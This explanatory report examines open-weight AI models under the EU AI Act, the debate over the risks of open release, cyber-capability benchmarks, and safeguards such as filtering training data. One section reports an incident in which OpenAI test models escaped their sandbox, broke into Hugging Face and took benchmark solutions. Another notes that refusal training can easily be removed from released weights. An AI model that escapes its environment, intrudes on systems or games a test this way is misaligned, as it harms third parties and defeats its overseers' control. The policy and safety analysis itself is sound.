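BLOOM was trained with nearly four times the amount of compute set in the guidelines. Its provider might be Hugging Face, if the company counts as the coordinator of BigScience. The provider's obligations depend on whether the licence, which prohibits a list of uses, qualifies for the open-source exemption. A developer could fairly easily defend the ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime, because such predictions put fundamental rights at risk. The ban on medical advice may be disproportionate because it covers all such advice. If the licence qualifies, the provider needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data;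 otherwise, it also has to write the documentation.

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the most capable open-weight models when it came out in July 2025, but its estimated training compute was only about 30 percent of the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. This estimate excludes the parameters that are idle for any given token, which are most of the model's roughly one trillion. Counting them all would give more than nine times the threshold. The estimate is probably somewhat low, because the Act also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data. Kimi K2 no longer represents the strongest open models, and a successor could pass the threshold by being larger or training on more text.

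Llama 3.1 405B did pass it. Meta would therefore owe the full set of duties under any licence.

### Models below the threshold

Because compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, the Act also lets the Commission designate a GPAI model below 10^25 FLOP as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria such as benchmark performance and number of users. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months. A very capable but efficiently trained open-weight model could lose its exemption this way.

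It is less clear that the Commission could designate a specialised model. The American company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a biology model that designs proteins, with about 10^24 FLOP. That is ten times the guideline for a GPAI model, but ESM3 does not generate language, images or video. Under the guidelines, models of weather or physical systems trained with the same amount of compute fall outside the rules, and ESM3 looks similar. The Commission can designate only GPAI models, so it probably could not designate a protein model, however dangerous its abilities were. It could argue that ESM3 is exceptionally general, though the model's tasks all concern proteins. The gap affects closed models as much as open ones, and EvolutionaryScale released the weights of only a much smaller version.

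### Open-washing

Critics call it "open-washing" when a company describes a model as open but withholds important parts of it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse examined more than 45 generative AI systems in *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024) and found that many of those described as open source were open-weight at best. They warned that lighter rules for open source made it urgent to check such claims.

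The Commission's licence test deals with part of this problem, but the Act does not require an open-source provider to release its training data. As inno3's *Open Source and AI* points out, the Act's definition guarantees neither access to the data nor the practical ability to reproduce the model. The definition is also weaker than the coalition's own standard for transparency about training data. A company can publish its weights, keep its data private, sell a premium version and still qualify for the open-source exemption. However, the exemption is fairly small. It removes two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative, and a company with business customers would probably write much of the documentation anyway.

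### The 2026 amendments and the start of enforcement

The 2026 regulation left Article 2(12) and the tiers for GPAI models unchanged. It mainly affects open developers through a new ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The Act's bans apply to open-source systems too. The new ban covers systems designed to generate such material. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and reproducibly do so without significant technical modification, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

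Lensa seems to have run Stable Diffusion without its safety filter, and a filter that anyone can easily switch off may not be an adequate safeguard under the new rule. Removing abuse images and other harmful combinations of data before training is likely to be more robust, because the effect stays in the weights. Recital 12 of the amending regulation lists data cleaning as a possible measure. It also says that the corrections a provider must make after misuse depend partly on how it released the system, for example as open source. The ban covers AI systems, not models, so it is uncertain how it applies to weights that a developer publishes without software. The ban also covers using a system to make the prohibited images, but the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity. The school cases that Thiel described will therefore mostly remain a matter for criminal law.

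The duties for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to the guidelines and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

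Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and followed a series of security incidents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients, so it is not known whether any publish open-weight models. The providers of BLOOM, Kimi K2, Llama 3.1 and other models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

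## 2023 to 2026: the risks of openly releasing capable models, and the replies

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* for keeping some future models closed, at least at first, partly because developers cannot recall downloaded weights. They accepted that open source had so far brought large net benefits to most software and AI development. They were concerned about models that match or outperform people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, because such models might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

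### The 2023 case for withholding some models

Seger and colleagues compared open release with access through an API. A company that runs an API can watch how customers use its model, inspect the data they fine-tune it on, and cut them off. A developer who publishes the weights gives up these controls permanently. Users can also remove the safeguards, some of which are only filters in the software around the model. Further training can undo others or add harmful abilities, and it costs far less than building a model from scratch. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest version of Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour.

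Experience with ordinary software seems to favour openness, because publishing code often helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers would find many of the bugs anyway, and a fix is usually simple, complete and quick to distribute. Seger and colleagues doubted that the same holds for AI. Developers often cannot tell what causes a model's fault, and their repairs are seldom complete. Users also have less reason to install them, because a safety update often removes something the model could do, whereas a security patch protects the person who installs it. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion that openness favours attackers tentative, since the balance varies by model and by use.

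This is a problem for the coalition's claim that openness makes AI safer, because finding a fault in an open model doesn't let anyone repair every copy. Seger and colleagues agreed that outside experts catch faults that developers miss, but they proposed other ways to get this benefit, such as giving independently chosen auditors private access, releasing models in stages and paying people who report dangerous behavior. Those measures would do little for a small company that wants full control of the model in its product.

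### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that researchers had mostly not shown how much danger open models add. Jernite was one of the 25 authors, as were people from GitHub and EleutherAI, so the reply came partly from members of the 2023 coalition. Kapoor and colleagues agreed that developers cannot recall weights and can barely monitor their use. But they wanted policymakers to judge marginal risk, the extra harm an open release makes possible beyond what closed models and other existing tools already allow. For example, a model that repeats facts about viruses from Wikipedia adds little risk.

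Their framework has six steps. They applied it to several kinds of misuse, including automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses software to find security flaws in other software:

1. **Identify the threat.** The attackers could be individual hackers, small groups or states.
2. **Assess the risk without open models.** Attackers already had automated tools, some of them free. They also needed only one usable flaw, while defenders had to guard against all of them.
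3. **Assess existing defences.** Organisations use several layers of protection, search their own software for flaws, and pay outsiders who report them.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this work with open models. Closed models were easier to monitor, but their providers could not reliably tell an attacker from a legitimate security researcher.
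5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders could use the same models, and had better access to their own systems.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. It also assumed that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

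Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. But when they applied the same steps to sexual images made without a person's consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable and good defences hard to find. Open image models could run on a laptop, people could fine-tune them to depict a specific person, and there were already documented victims. Their judgment fits what Thiel said about models based on Stable Diffusion.

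Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete, including the cybersecurity analysis by Seger and colleagues. They acknowledged that an incomplete study could still be right. The evidence on biological weapons was also unsettled. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding relevant information. Seger and colleagues cited Anthropic's view that the effect was probably small in 2023 but could become substantial within two to three years.

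Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, with one group writing about models that developers might soon build and the other about models that people could already download. Kapoor and colleagues admitted that their framework could not determine whether to release a model, because it did not weigh benefits against risks or cover unknown dangers. Waiting for evidence is also riskier when a release cannot be undone. The choice of baseline matters too, because each new open model may add little risk compared with the last one even as the total grows.

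### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models trail closed ones by only a few months, defenders have that long to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page summarising the research group's studies, gives the most recent estimate of this lag for cyber capabilities. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

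The gap in general capability appears to be shorter. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months. The average difference on its index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published more detailed cyber tests in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as analysing unfamiliar programs, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a longer test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this test as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to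 ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The simulated networks in these tests had no active defenders, so a model that succeeded on them could not necessarily break into a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

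Open models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one long test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for hosted access, where the host could still watch for misuse. Running a very large model privately avoids that monitoring but takes much more hardware and skill.

### Evidence of misuse since 2024

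By late 2026 there was official evidence that attackers were using open models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software, originally developed for authorised security testing, lets AI agents carry out attacks.

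The resellers matter for marginal risk because they give attackers access to closed models too, so some of these attacks would presumably have happened without open weights. The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, with tools that gave them no new capability. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The harm so far seems to come mainly from speed, scale and persistence, which is still a marginal risk, particularly for organisations that are slow to fix known flaws.

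The NCSC had earlier forecast that capable open models would make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. A week after the November report, it published a more urgent post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which Peter Haigh wrote that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

An experiment that Epoch AI published in October shows how an open model can make delays in patching more dangerous. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. They did this for research, and a closed model without safeguards might do the same. But in 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found no evidence that malicious users had automated even the search for flaws.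 Their low estimate of cyber risk now needs revising, although neither Epoch's experiment nor the NCSC's report measures how many attacks open models have added.

### Safeguards for open weights

Developers of open models have come to accept much of the 2023 case about the risks of open release. Z.AI staff helped write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The framework states that a release cannot be reversed, that developers lose sight of how people use the model, and that users can remove its safety features or weaken them by accident through ordinary fine-tuning. It concludes that developers should set stricter capability limits for releasing a model's weights than for offering it through an API.

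Tse and colleagues nevertheless consider the benefits substantial. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the scientific evidence, as saying that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk of releasing weights. They also list it among reports that stress the urgent need to manage dangerous capabilities and unmonitored misuse. So the report does not support a blanket rule for or against open release.

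The usual safeguards do not work well after a model's weights are released. A common one is training the model to decline harmful requests, but AISI found that people with the weights can often easily reverse this training. Refusals also barely hindered AISI's own tests.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), including researchers from EleutherAI and AISI, tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models were substantially resistant to this training,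 whereas safeguards added after training had generally failed to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

Even after filtering, the models could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers measured knowledge related to biological threats, not anyone's ability to make a weapon. Filtering would probably be harder to apply to cyberattacks, because the knowledge needed to exploit a flaw overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to fix it. A model without that knowledge would be of little use to a company under attack, as Hugging Face was in July 2026.

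### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack began with a safety test at OpenAI, which was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and run them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous activity.

The test environment gave the models no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions. They broke into Hugging Face's systems using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took test solutions from its production database.

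Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, gives the target's account of the attack. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, then moved through several internal systems over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. When the disclosure was published, Hugging Face did not know whose models were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own five days later.

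Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Its staff then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models through APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers, so no stolen credentials or attack data had to leave the company. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

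Some press accounts overstate the role of the Chinese model. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese model. But the company wrote in its disclosure that it used GLM-5.2 in the investigation that followed. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model ready to run on their own infrastructure, and added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

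### The dispute over what followed

Supporters of open models argue that the episode shows why defenders need them. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The episode also undercuts Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 assumption that defenders would have better access to the best tools. The attacking models had their safeguards reduced, while the defenders could not get hosted models to read their logs.

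Critics can point to the same facts. OpenAI had to weaken its models' safeguards for the test, but anyone can do that to an open-weight model. If an open model matched GPT-5.6 Sol, many people could attempt similar attacks, and no company could shut the model down. If Epoch's estimated lag of six to seven months holds, an open model could reach that level in early 2027. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes one critic, Papadatos, who says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

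Vetted access to closed models is a possible compromise. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its cyber capabilities, but only after the attack. Earlier approval might have prevented the refusals, but it would not have let Hugging Face keep the logs on its own computers. A small organisation also might not get approval before it needed help.

The US government was reportedly considering a ban on leading Chinese models. On 24 July, according to Perrigo, many companies signed an open letter urging it not to ban open-weight models. The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and OpenAI and Google signed later. On 27 July, dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced an alliance to develop open-source AI for cyber defence.

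Anthropic did not join the alliance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never advocated a ban and would not support one. He wanted the government to test every model, open or closed, above a certain level of capability before release. This would not treat open developers as dangerous by default, but a failed test would matter more for them because they cannot fix or withdraw a model once people have copied it.

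Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made a stronger argument than his company had in its disclosure. "We defended ourselves with an open model," he told CBS in August (Stan, 2026, *American models broke into Hugging Face*). Stan noted that Delangue's wider case for open development is convenient for his company. Delangue's argument also differs from the one Jernite made in 2023.

In September, Delangue addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting that also included Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), a sympathetic account from a French outlet that promotes open source, reports three main points. Delangue said the greatest danger was the concentration of AI models in a few private companies, rather than the models' power. He argued that vital infrastructure should not depend on systems that outsiders cannot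 inspect. He also called for rules requiring companies to publish full records of what their AI agents do when they escape a test environment.

The first point is strongest when defenders lack tools that attackers already have. It is weaker when a closed model is more capable than anything attackers can obtain, since publishing its weights would give it to attackers as well as defenders. The demand for records does not depend on open weights. Hugging Face's late-July report on the break-in was 23 pages long, while OpenAI released seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A disclosure rule could have forced OpenAI to publish more, but it would be much less useful against someone running an open-weight model privately, because the model's developer would have no records to disclose.
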